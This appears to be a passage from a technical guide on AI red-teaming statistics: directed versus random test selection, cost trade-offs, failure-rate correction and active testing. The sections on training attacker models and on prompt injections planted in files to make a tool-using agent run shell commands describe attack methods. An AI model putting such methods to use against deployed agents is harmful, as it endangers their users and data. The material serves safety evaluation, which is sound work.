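If a repaired cell still failed more than 5% of the time, the 60 new attacks in the last row would probably reveal it, but they could miss a rarer failure, which might be severe. If the testers later split a cell or add a language, they should recalculate the old figures on the new grid before comparing campaigns.

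## When directed testing does worse than random testing

Directed testing is worthwhile only if it finds more failures than random testing does with the same effort. Software engineers have studied this question since the 1980s by comparing random testing with partition testing, in which the tester divides a program's possible inputs into groups and tests some inputs from each. These groups correspond to a red team's cells.

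### When dividing the test space helps

In the late 1970s, one textbook called random testing probably the poorest method, while another recommended it for the final test of a program. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) recounts how Duran and Ntafos investigated the dispute in 1984 with simulations and experiments. With the same number of tests, partition testing found faults only slightly more often than random testing. They concluded that random testing would probably take less effort per fault if dividing up the inputs took much work. Two other teams repeated the comparison under a wider range of conditions and got similar results.

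Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, examined the conditions that decide which method does better. If a share θ of all inputs causes a failure, n random tests find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ.

If the tester instead runs n₁ tests in a cell with failure rate θ₁, n₂ tests in a cell with failure rate θ₂, and so on, the probability is

1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × …

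For example, suppose 1% of all possible tests would make a target fail, and the testers can run 100 tests. They divide the test space into ten cells of equal size and believe one cell is weak. The table shows their chance of finding at least one failure.

| Plan | All failures in the favoured cell | All failures in one other cell | Failures spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random tests | 63% | 63% | 63% |
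| Ten tests in each cell | 65% | 65% | 63% |
| 55 tests in the favoured cell, five in each of the others | 99.7% | 41% | 63% |

The directed plan almost always finds a failure if the testers favour the right cell, but it does much worse than random testing if they favour the wrong one. If every cell fails equally often, the choice of plan makes no difference.

When all the failures are in one cell, the testers have to be at least 38% sure of their choice before the directed plan has a better chance than random testing of finding a failure. A blind guess would be right only 10% of the time. On average, blind guessing finds as many failures as random testing, but a few campaigns find five or six and many find none.

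The even split never does worse than random testing in this example. Weyuker and Jeng proved this wherever the failures are, as long as the cells are the same size and get the same number of tests. Chen and colleagues describe later proofs that extend the guarantee to cells of different sizes if each gets tests in proportion to its size. No other allocation has this guarantee.

Splitting tests evenly across cells can be a poor choice when the cells differ in size. If one cell contains 91% of the test space and all of the failures, and nine others contain 1% each, ten tests per cell have only a 10% chance of finding a failure, compared with 63% for 100 random tests. A red team can estimate a cell's size as the share of the attacker model's undirected tests that fall in it.

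Proportional testing is guaranteed to do no worse than random testing, but it usually does only slightly better. In a study of published programs with planted errors, a refined version improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average.

These guarantees assume that the testers know nothing about where the failures are. A directed campaign learns from its results, so it can recover from a bad first choice if it keeps testing the other cells. Gutjahr (1999) also found that partition testing compares better with random testing when the analysis treats failure rates as uncertain, as they are before testing starts.

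### The break-even rule

The comparisons above give each method the same number of tests, but directed tests often cost more. If a random test costs c_r and exposes a failure with probability p_r, and a directed test costs c_d and exposes one with probability p_d, then directed testing finds more failures for the same money only if

p_d / p_r > c_d / c_r.

Suppose a random test uses one unit of the testing budget and a directed test uses five, and the target fails 2% of random tests and 8% of directed tests. A budget of 1,000 units allows 1,000 random tests, which find 20 failures on average, or 200 directed tests, which find 16. Because each directed test uses five times as much of the budget, directed testing finds more failures only if the target fails directed tests more than five times as often as random ones, which here means more than 10% of the time.

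The cost ratio depends on how expensive the test itself is. If choosing each test costs 4 cents, and writing, running and judging a single prompt costs 1 cent, a directed test costs five times as much as a random one. If the test is a long agent task that costs $1, the same selector adds only 4%, and a directed failure rate above 2.08% finds more failures per dollar than a random rate of 2%. An elaborate selector therefore makes most sense for expensive tests. In the scheduling study of 30 jailbreak attacks, the selector used more than three times as many tokens as the attacks did.

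If the predictor needs training, that also uses a fixed amount of the budget. If the directed rate in the example were 12%, 200 directed tests would find 24 failures, more than random testing would. But if training the predictor took 200 of the 1,000 units, the rest would cover only 160 tests, which would find about 19 failures, fewer than random testing. Directed testing would then find more failures only with a budget above 1,200 units.

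For a developer who wants to repair the target, the rule should count distinct failures. If a third of the 24 directed failures and a tenth of the 20 random failures were repeats, directed testing would have found 16 distinct failures and random testing 18.

### Why random testing can lead early on

Failure rates also change during a campaign, so which method is ahead can depend on when the testers stop. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) models this for a very good directed method. It assumes that a program's inputs fall into groups whose members behave alike, and that the directed method never tests the same group twice. Random testing repeats groups, but each directed test takes c times as long as a random one.

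In one of their examples, 15 of 1,000 equal-sized groups contain an error, and a directed test takes twice as long as a random one. After 800 units of time, the directed method has found six errors on average and random testing about eight. After 1,600 units, both have found 12. From then on the directed method is ahead, because most random tests land in groups that earlier tests have already reached.

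They also calculated how slow a directed test can be before random testing is the faster way to reach groups that contain a share x of all inputs. For large x, the limit is approximately

c < 1 / (e × x × (1 − x)),

where e is about 2.718. For 90% of inputs, the limit is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a directed one must take less than 41. This is the most generous limit for any set of group sizes. When all the groups are the same size, the limit is −ln(1 − x)/x, or about 2.6 for 90% of inputs.

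Böhme and Paul propose starting with random tests and switching to the directed method when random testing is expected to take longer to reach a new group than one directed test takes. If the groups are equal in size and a directed test takes c times as long as a random one, the switch comes after random testing has reached a share 1 − 1/c of the groups. That share is half if a directed test takes twice as long and 80% if it takes five times as long.

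Their exact figures don't carry over to language models, because the same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, so one test can't show how a whole group behaves. Their simulations also include a case that favours directed testing, with a few huge groups and a very large number of tiny ones. Random testing rarely reaches the tiny groups, so the directed method can be much slower and still do better. A well-defended target with rare failures may be more like this case.

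### The dispute over adaptive random testing

Adaptive random testing spreads tests evenly over a program's inputs, on the theory that failure-causing inputs tend to be close together. In a common version, the tester generates several random candidates and runs the one farthest from all earlier tests. Many papers reported that this method found a first failure in fewer tests than ordinary random testing.

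In *Adaptive random testing*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) argued that this measure left out the time spent calculating distances. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with artificial errors. On a small program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within a few milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. Even when they fixed a small number of tests and ignored calculation time, the adaptive method did only slightly better. It compares each candidate with every earlier test, so ten times as many tests require about 100 times as many comparisons.

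Bertrand Meyer, whose group at ETH had developed one of the criticised methods, replied in a blog post, *Testing insights* (2011). The method usually needed fewer tests to find a fault, but took 1.6 times as long on average. Meyer pointed out that his group's paper had reported this prominently, and agreed that total time is what counts. But he rejected evidence from artificial errors, because they may not resemble the mistakes programmers really make, and said his own group had tested real software.

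The objection about time is weaker for red-teaming when the selector only compares embeddings. Comparing a new prompt with 10,000 stored ones takes milliseconds, much less time than a typical model takes to answer. The objection still applies when the selector is a large language model.

### Attackers that lose variety as they improve

A directed campaign may also train its attacker model on earlier results. One common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the attacker write a group of attacks for the same request. It then makes each attack more or less likely according to

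(reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation.

If four attacks out of 16 succeed and a success earns 1, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The four successes get the same credit whether they use four different ideas or all use the same one.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) used GRPO to train an attacker model and a defender model in alternation. The attacks became highly effective, but their variety tended to collapse during training, and two recent techniques meant to prevent this did not solve the problem.

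Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the loss of attack diversity in three training runs with Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and Phi-4-mini as the defender. Each run updated the attacker 24 times and the defender 12 times, and rewarded the attacker only for success. At each check, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava measured how far apart the eight attacks were in an embedding, then divided the total by the same figure for the untrained attacker.

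| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety kept | 63% | 61% | 63% |
| Variety kept, comparing attacks of similar length | 71% | 68% | 72% |
| First-attempt success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Most common strategy's share of successes in the last round of training attacks | 79% | 63% | 32% |

Both models were learning, so a rise in success against the current defender could have meant that the attacker had improved or that the defender had weakened, and a fall could have hidden progress by the attacker. Tava therefore scored every version of the attacker against a frozen copy of the original defender, so the rise in success in the table must come from the attacker. The variety measure does not involve the defender.

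Part of the apparent loss of variety came from attacks growing longer during training, up to about twice their original length in one run. Longer texts tend to be closer together in the embedding. Among attacks of similar length, the loss was about 30% instead of nearly 40%. In Run 2, variety rose to 166% of its starting value after two updates before it fell, so an early check would have missed the decline.

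Run 3 lost as much variety as the others by this measure, but its successes were spread over four main strategies. A campaign should therefore track strategies as well as distances between texts.

The narrower attacker still succeeded on all 26 requests within eight attempts in every run, while the untrained attacker succeeded on 15% to 23% of them. The loss of variety matters most to a developer who wants to know how many different kinds of attack work.

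All three runs used the same 26 requests, and Tava ended training after seeing checkpoints with low variety, which makes the final results look more certain than they are. The experiment also had no comparison group, so it could not identify the cause.

Tava's follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), added comparison groups, including one where the attacker trained against a fixed defender. After 12 iterations, that attacker had kept 49.6% of its variety, while an attacker whose defender was also learning had kept 89.1%. The target stays fixed in most red-teaming campaigns, so an attacker trained during the campaign may lose variety quickly.

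Attacks similar to earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks similar to earlier failures, so the attacker gained by repeating itself. Tava attributes the narrowing range of attacks to rewarding the attacker only for success.

### Rewards for variety

One remedy is to reward variety as well as success, but the result depends on how the reward measures variety. *PIPETTE* (2026) studied attackers trained to write prompt injections. It reports that they could satisfy ordinary variety rewards by rewording a few strategies, and that their estimated coverage of unseen attacks stopped improving during training. Its solution is to keep a running record of the strategies already found and give an extra reward for attacks that the record does not cover.

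*CoFiBreak* (2026) also rewards new strategies rather than new wording. Against leading models, its attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful fine-grained strategies as the strongest competing method. Judging the strategies cost about $24 per training run, which is little compared with the cost of a large campaign. But the list of strategies is fixed, so it can't include new ones as they appear.

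Rewarding variety can reduce the success rate, as it did in Jain and colleagues' experiment with questions about photographs, or make training fail. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes adding a reward for variety when training Qwen3-8B as an attacker. With one combination of settings, the attacker succeeded slightly less often on the kinds of goals used in training but more often on other kinds, and its successful attacks became more varied. With the settings that had worked best without the reward, adding it made training collapse, and the attacker hardly ever succeeded. A team that adds such a reward should compare the new attacker with the original before using it in a campaign.

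### Targeted runs that missed their aim

In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-4o-mini that could use files, email, the web and a command shell. They planted malicious instructions in files and searched for ways to make the agent carry them out. Their search method, Go-Explore, saves the situations it has reached and returns to the less-visited ones to explore further.

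The team counted a finding whenever an automatic detector flagged the agent's behaviour. They counted a verified attack only if a planted instruction led directly to a dangerous action and the action succeeded. Between 70% and 90% of findings were false positives.

Some runs used prompts intended to make the agent execute shell commands. None of them found a shell attack.

| Search | Guardrail | Time | Findings | Verified attacks |
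|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Off | 150 seconds | 1 | 0 |
| General | On | 150 seconds | 4 | 0 |
| Aimed at shell commands | Off | 120 seconds | 2 | 0 |
| Aimed at shell commands | On | 120 seconds | 3 | 0 |

Another 150-second run that was not aimed at shell commands found six verified attacks, including two shell attacks and two that ran code remotely. It made 411 tool calls, while each targeted run made ten.

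Each row in the table is a single run, all the runs used the same random seed (the number that sets a program's random choices), and the targeted runs had less time, so the table doesn't establish that targeting made the search worse. In a separate experiment, targeted prompts produced 13 findings and one verified attack, while the baseline produced two findings and no verified attacks, but that experiment also had only one run for each method.

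Bhatt and colleagues repeated only one comparison with several seeds. It tested two ways of deciding whether the search had reached a new situation. One considered only the names of the tools the agent had used, and the other also considered messages, tool inputs and outputs. The table shows the number of findings.

| Seed | 42 | 123 | 456 | 789 | 1337 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
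| Full record | 16 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4.6 |

The full record looks more than twice as good on average, but the whole difference comes from seed 42. Over the other four seeds, each method had seven findings. Most of the study's other experiments used only seed 42.

Bhatt and colleagues compared searches with and without extra rewards for promising behaviour. Findings fell from 16 to 1 with the rewards, and they conclude that rewards harm the search. But a single pair of runs can't support that conclusion, because changing only the seed moved the count between 0 and 16.

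They suggest that averaging three or four seeds makes the results much steadier, but caution that they checked only one ordering of the seeds. The order matters a great deal. In reverse order, the full-record results average 1.75 after four seeds and 4.6 after five. With this much variation, reliably detecting the difference between 1.8 and 4.6 would take roughly 45 runs of each method.

Adding independent runs also has limits. In another experiment without the guardrail, about 20 agents with different seeds found four types of attack. Increasing the number of agents to 100 raised the count of attacks to 54 but added no new types.

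### Designing a fair comparison

To find out whether directing the tests helps, a red team needs to compare campaigns that differ only in how they choose tests. Zymet and colleagues' comparison of learned and random selection came close to this standard, but CART's comparison with static replay did not.

A fair comparison could work as follows:

1. Freeze the target, the attacker model and the judge, and let every rule choose from the same options. If the attacker has to learn during the campaign, start each run from the same saved copy.
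2. Give each rule the same total budget in money or time. Charge it for choosing tests, training predictors, invalid tests, judging and human checks.
3. Include random choice and a cheap rule, such as a fixed ranking, as baselines.
4. Decide the number of runs, the stopping point and the rule for distinct failures before starting.
5. Run every rule with several random seeds and report each run.
6. Ask people to confirm the failures without telling them which rule found each one, so that neither judge errors nor the reviewers' expectations favour one rule.
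7. Record the number of distinct failures at several levels of spending, because the method that leads early may not lead at the end.

It is better to compare directed and random testing by how many distinct failures each finds than by the chance of finding at least one, which many older software studies used. In *Test Case Selection With and Without Replacement*, Leung, Tse and colleagues proposed the expected number of distinct failures as a measure for this reason. They were writing about software testing, where testers face the same choice between strategies.

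The table shows invented results for five pairs of campaigns with the same total cost.

| Pair | Distinct failures, random | Distinct failures, directed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 22 | +8 |
| 2 | 11 | 9 | −2 |
| 3 | 16 | 19 | +3 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | −2 |
| 5 | 13 | 21 | +8 |
| Average | 13.2 | 16.2 | +3.0 |

A team that ran only the first pair would report that directed testing found 57% more failures. With all five pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from about −3 to +9, so random testing could be better. Detecting an average difference of three with 80% probability would take about 22 pairs. If the team can't run that many, it can report the interval and leave the question open.

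The comparison also needs an independent check for failures that the directed campaign missed. After both campaigns, testers can run new random tests in the cells that the directed campaign rarely tested. They should use a different attacker model or human testers, because the original attacker may be unable to write some kinds of test. If 0.5% of tests in those cells would fail, about 600 tests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

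Testers can then count how many of the failures from this check each campaign had already found. Suppose the check reveals 12 distinct failures, and the random campaign had found five of them while the directed campaign had found one. The directed campaign may still have found more failures in total, but a developer who relied on it alone would have missed 11 of these 12.

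## Reporting failure rates from tests aimed at weak points

A campaign that finds the weak cells will record a high failure rate, because it runs most of its tests in them. Suppose 95% of a product's use fails 0.1% of the time and the other 5% fails 10% of the time. The failure rate that users meet is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00595, or about 0.6%.

A directed campaign that puts 80% of its tests in the weak part records

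0.20 × 0.001 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.0802, or about 8%.

The 8% failure rate is more than 13 times the true rate, even if every test is valid and every verdict is correct. Running more tests with the same split makes the 8% more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the true rate.

Failure rates on tests aimed at weak points can be far higher than those in ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 17.8% of responses in the harassment category were unsafe on conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. On conversations broadly representative of ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of turns would potentially break its harassment policy, a rate about 300 times lower. OpenAI warns that the error rates on the first set do not represent average traffic.

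### Reweighting by share of use

The simplest correction takes four steps:

1. Divide the tests into parts, such as cells or groups of cells.
2. Calculate the failure rate in each part.
3. Find each part's share of real use, for example from usage logs.
4. Multiply each failure rate by its share of use and add the results.

In the example, this gives 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, which is the true rate of about 0.6%.

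A real campaign has to estimate the rates for each part. Of 1,000 tests, 800 go to the weak part and find about 80 failures. The other 200 go to the strong part and have an 82% chance of finding none, in which case the corrected rate is 0.5%. If they find one, the corrected rate rises to nearly 1%, because that failure counts as much as 76 failures in the weak part.

The estimate is right on average, but it needs an error range. After 200 tests with no failures, the strong part's failure rate could still plausibly be 1.5%, which would make the overall rate about 1.9%.

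### Importance weighting

Reweighting by part assumes that the campaign treated all the tests in a part alike. A failure predictor may give every test a different chance of selection. Importance weighting handles this by giving each test its own weight:

weight = chance of the test in real use / chance that the campaign selects it.

The corrected rate is the sum of the weights of the failed tests, divided by the total number of tests. In the example, a test in the weak part has a weight of 0.05/0.80, or 0.0625, and one in the strong part has a weight of 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. On average, the 1,000 tests find 80 failures in the weak part and 0.2 in the strong part, so the corrected rate is

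(80 × 0.0625 + 0.2 × 4.75) / 1,000 = 0.00595.

The selection probabilities can change after every test, as long as the system logs them at the time. With Thompson sampling, testers can estimate them by repeating the random draws thousands of times before each choice and counting how often each cell would be chosen.

Pinterest uses this method to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. As Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain, the company samples posts every day with a probability based on

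number of views × (risk score + a small constant).

An existing safety model supplies the risk score, and a separate language model labels the sampled posts. In three policy areas, using the risk score made violating posts 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. Dividing by each post's selection probability removes that excess from the final estimate. For some types of content, Meta also samples more heavily where violations are more likely.

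A poor risk score should make Pinterest's estimate less precise without biasing it. When the company updates the scoring model, it calculates the estimate with both the old and new versions and checks that the results agree. Pinterest keeps its actual rates confidential, so the published evidence that the correction works comes from statistical theory and a simulation.

Very large weights are the main practical problem. If a predictor makes one kind of test a hundredth as likely to be selected as it would be to occur in real use, a single failure of that kind counts as 100 failures. In a campaign of 1,000 tests, that adds ten percentage points to the estimated failure rate. Uesato and colleagues' risk estimator, which also weights failures by selection probability, has the same weakness when the predictor is wrong.

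Drawing some of the tests at random from real use limits how much a single failure can raise the estimated failure rate. If 10% of the tests are drawn this way, no test's weight can exceed 10, so one failure in 1,000 tests can add at most one percentage point to the estimate.

Dobi and colleagues also report an effective sample size, which shows how uneven the weights are:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

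For the 1,000 tests in the example, it is about 220. This figure is too pessimistic here, because nearly all the failures come from tests with small weights. The corrected estimate is slightly more precise than one from 1,000 random tests.

### What breaks the corrections

If all 1,000 tests go to the weak part, the campaign provides no information about the other 95% of use, and the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 95.5%. Leaving the strong part out of the calculation amounts to assuming that it fails as often as the weak part.

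A rule that always tests the worst cell gives every other cell no chance of selection, so importance weights can't correct its results. UCB has the same problem. Weights are also hard to calculate when an attacker model writes new prompts, because testers rarely know how likely the model, or a user, was to write a particular prompt. A red team has no list of possible attacks comparable to Pinterest's list of the posts its users saw.

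Testers can still reweight the results by part, but this corrects only for the share of prompts in each part. If the attacker model's prompts in the weak part succeed 20% of the time and users' prompts there succeed 10% of the time, the corrected rate will be 1.1% instead of the actual rate for users, 0.6%.

The prompts may not belong in their category. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test whether models broke OpenAI's policy on political activities. Only one was a prompt that a model would clearly have broken the policy by answering. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, so a high success rate in that category was weak evidence of unsafe behaviour.

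Choosing tests based on earlier results can make measured failure rates too low. Suppose a cell fails half the time, and the selection rule allows a second test only if the first finds a failure. Half of such campaigns record a failure rate of 0%, and the rest record 50% or 100%, averaging 75%. The average across all campaigns is therefore 37.5%, although the true rate is 50%. The rule drops cells whose early tests happen to find few failures, so later tests never correct their low estimates. Importance weighting avoids this bias only if every cell keeps some chance of selection at every step.

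If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the raw rate in the example rises from 8.0% to 8.9%, but the corrected rate more than doubles, from 0.6% to 1.6%. Reweighting gives most weight to the strong part, where nearly all the recorded failures would be the judge's mistakes. Testers should therefore adjust for the judge's errors within each part before reweighting.

**There is no agreed distribution of use.** A developer can measure how people use a product, but attackers choose their inputs and may concentrate on a weakness once they know about it. If the weak part's share of use grows from 5% to 20%, the overall failure rate rises from 0.6% to 2.1%, even though the target has not changed. For a determined attacker who uses only the weak part, the failure rate is 10%.

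Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers state the distribution of attack goals behind a success rate, the criteria for success, and the attacker's resources. Testers can also publish the rate for each part of the distribution, so that readers can weight the parts by their own assumptions about use.

Developers have an advantage because they can see real conversations. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI sampled past ChatGPT conversations uniformly and had the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the last response in each. The company forecast that 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would violate the harassment policy. To check the method, OpenAI ran it on the older GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2.

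*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, in an earlier study of GPT-5.4, the forecasts got the direction of change right 92% of the time for categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

The GPT-5.6 sample left out conversations with images or other media, and those from users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also reflects how people used the previous model, so it can't include attacks that people will develop for the new one. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't run this kind of test, because the conversations are private.

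### Neyman allocation

If the main goal is to estimate the overall failure rate, testers can choose the split that makes the estimate as precise as possible. This is Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It gives each part a number of tests proportional to

share of use × √(failure rate × (1 − failure rate)).

The square root measures how much individual results vary within the part. In the example, it is 0.032 for the strong part and 0.30 for the weak part. Multiplying by the shares of use gives 0.030 and 0.015, so the strong part gets two thirds of the tests. It rarely fails, but it covers so much of the product's use that a small error in its estimated failure rate has a large effect on the total.

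The table compares four ways to use 1,000 tests. The standard error, in percentage points, is the typical size of the error in the corrected rate.

| Plan | Tests, strong part | Tests, weak part | Expected failures | Raw rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 950 | 50 | 6 | 0.6% | 0.23 |
| Neyman allocation | 667 | 333 | 34 | 3.4% | 0.14 |
| Directed campaign | 200 | 800 | 80 | 8.0% | 0.22 |
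| Weak part only | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | No estimate |

Simple random testing would need about 2,900 tests to match the precision of Neyman allocation. Putting every test in the weak part would find the most failures, counting repeats, but testers then couldn't estimate the overall rate. The directed campaign is a reasonable compromise here because it finds 13 times as many failures as testing in proportion to use, and its corrected rate is about as precise.

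Neyman allocation depends on the failure rates the testers are trying to estimate, so they need a pilot first. Suppose they run 100 tests in each part and find ten failures in the weak part and none in the strong part. Allocating by the observed rates would give the strong part no further tests. If they instead estimate each rate by the mean of the Beta distribution, the strong part's estimated rate is about 1%, and it gets 86% of the next 1,000 tests. That is more than the ideal two thirds, but the standard error from those tests is still only 0.16 percentage points.

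ProEval, the Google DeepMind system by Huang and colleagues, likewise has a separate rule for selecting questions when estimating the overall error rate. It picks the question whose answer would most reduce the uncertainty in that rate. The choice doesn't depend on what the answers turn out to be, so the system can plan a batch of questions in advance.

### Active testing of language models

Active testing applies these ideas to ordinary model evaluations, where the expensive step is often getting a correct label for each question. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a second model, called a surrogate, to choose which questions to label. They gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and did not train it further. They were more likely to select questions on which the surrogate and the model being tested disagreed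 more.

The average loss on the selected questions would be biased, so they weighted each result with an estimator called LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator). The weight is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1],

where N is the number of questions in the pool, M is the number the testers can afford to label, m is the position of this question in the sequence, and q is the chance it had of selection at that point. With 1,000 questions and 100 labels, the first question selected has a weight of 1 if its chance was 1 in 1,000. Its weight is 0.32 if its chance was four times as high, and 3.7 if it was a quarter as high.

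On four text-classification datasets, with Llama 2 models as targets, this reduced the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with uniform sampling. A surrogate with seven billion parameters worked well even for a target with 70 billion. The team also developed a way to estimate the error from a single run, since real evaluations are normally run only once. This method's approximate 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time.

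The method did badly in one setting, where the 70-billion-parameter model was both surrogate and target on a set of film-review sentences. The cause was wrong labels, which affected 75% of the 45 sentences on which the target had the highest loss. A model that is confident about a mislabelled sentence gives it little chance of selection, so the sentence probably got a very large weight whenever it was selected. Removing sentences with very high losses solved the problem. A red team whose judge makes mistakes could have the same problem, but it can't discard surprising failures so easily, because some of them will be real.

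*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, from May 2026, examined why LURE lost its advantage over uniform sampling when answers were longer than one token. The paper concludes that LURE's weights were the problem. When the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the target, that question has a low chance of selection and a very large weight. Another likely cause was that the surrogate's uncertainty about individual words mixed up differences in wording with differences in meaning, but measuring uncertainty about meaning instead did not help.

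The paper's own method therefore uses groups instead of individual weights:

1. The surrogate answers every question ten times.
2. The method measures how much the meaning of those answers varies, and sorts the questions into five groups. Questions whose answers all agree form one group.
3. It estimates the variation in the target's results within each group from how often the surrogate's answers agree.
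4. It divides the labels among the groups by an approximate Neyman rule, with a constant added so that no group gets too few.
5. It samples at random within each group and weights the group averages by size.

A poor surrogate can make this method less efficient but can't bias it, because selection within each group is random.

With 70 labels, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than with uniform sampling. The table shows how many labels each method needed to reach the same precision.

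| Benchmark | Uniform sampling | Approximate Neyman | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

These savings are much smaller than in the two-part example, where Neyman allocation needed about a third as many tests as random sampling. The groups in that example have very different failure rates, while a surrogate can only partly separate easy questions from hard ones. On MMLU-Redux, the approximate method reduced the average error by 16%, and allocation with perfect knowledge of the variation in each group would have reduced it by 17%, so better groups would help more than a better allocation rule.

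Huang and colleagues' results also suggest caution about importance weights. They compared four importance-weighted methods with random sampling on nine benchmarks, labelling 1% of the questions. The weighted methods had a lower average error in only 13 of the 36 comparisons. ProEval did better on all nine when it could use other models' results on the same questions, but a red team has no such results for tests it has just generated.

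None of these studies measured attacks on a defended system. The May 2026 study covered only answers that a program could check, and red-teaming seldom produces such answers. For now, reweighting by part and checking against a random sample is safer for a red team than using a more elaborate estimator.

### What to report

A report on a directed campaign should give readers enough information to recalculate the failure rate under different assumptions. In addition to the coverage figures, it should state:

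- **The selection rule.** This includes its settings, the starting estimates, the size of the random reserve and whether the rule changed during the campaign. If the rule was random, the log should contain the selection probability for every test.
- **Tests and failures in each cell.** A cell with no failures in five tests should look different from one with no failures in 500. The judge's error rates should also appear by cell wherever people have checked enough responses.
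- **A random comparison sample.** These tests should come from real use if possible, with the same judge and target. If 2 of 300 fail, the rate is 0.7%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 2.4%. A corrected rate of 5% would then suggest that the shares of use are wrong or that the attacker's prompts are harder than users' prompts.
- **Raw and corrected rates.** In the running example, the report could say that 80 of 1,000 directed tests failed (8%), and that the estimated rate in ordinary use is 0.5% and could plausibly be as high as 1.9%. It should name the source of the shares of use and show how the result changes if attackers favour the weak part.
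- **What the campaign did not test.** This covers empty cells, languages and media that the attacker model could not produce, defence layers that were switched off, and any part of real use that the tests did not represent. If the report can't put a limit on the failure rate there, it should say that the overall rate applies only to the parts tested.
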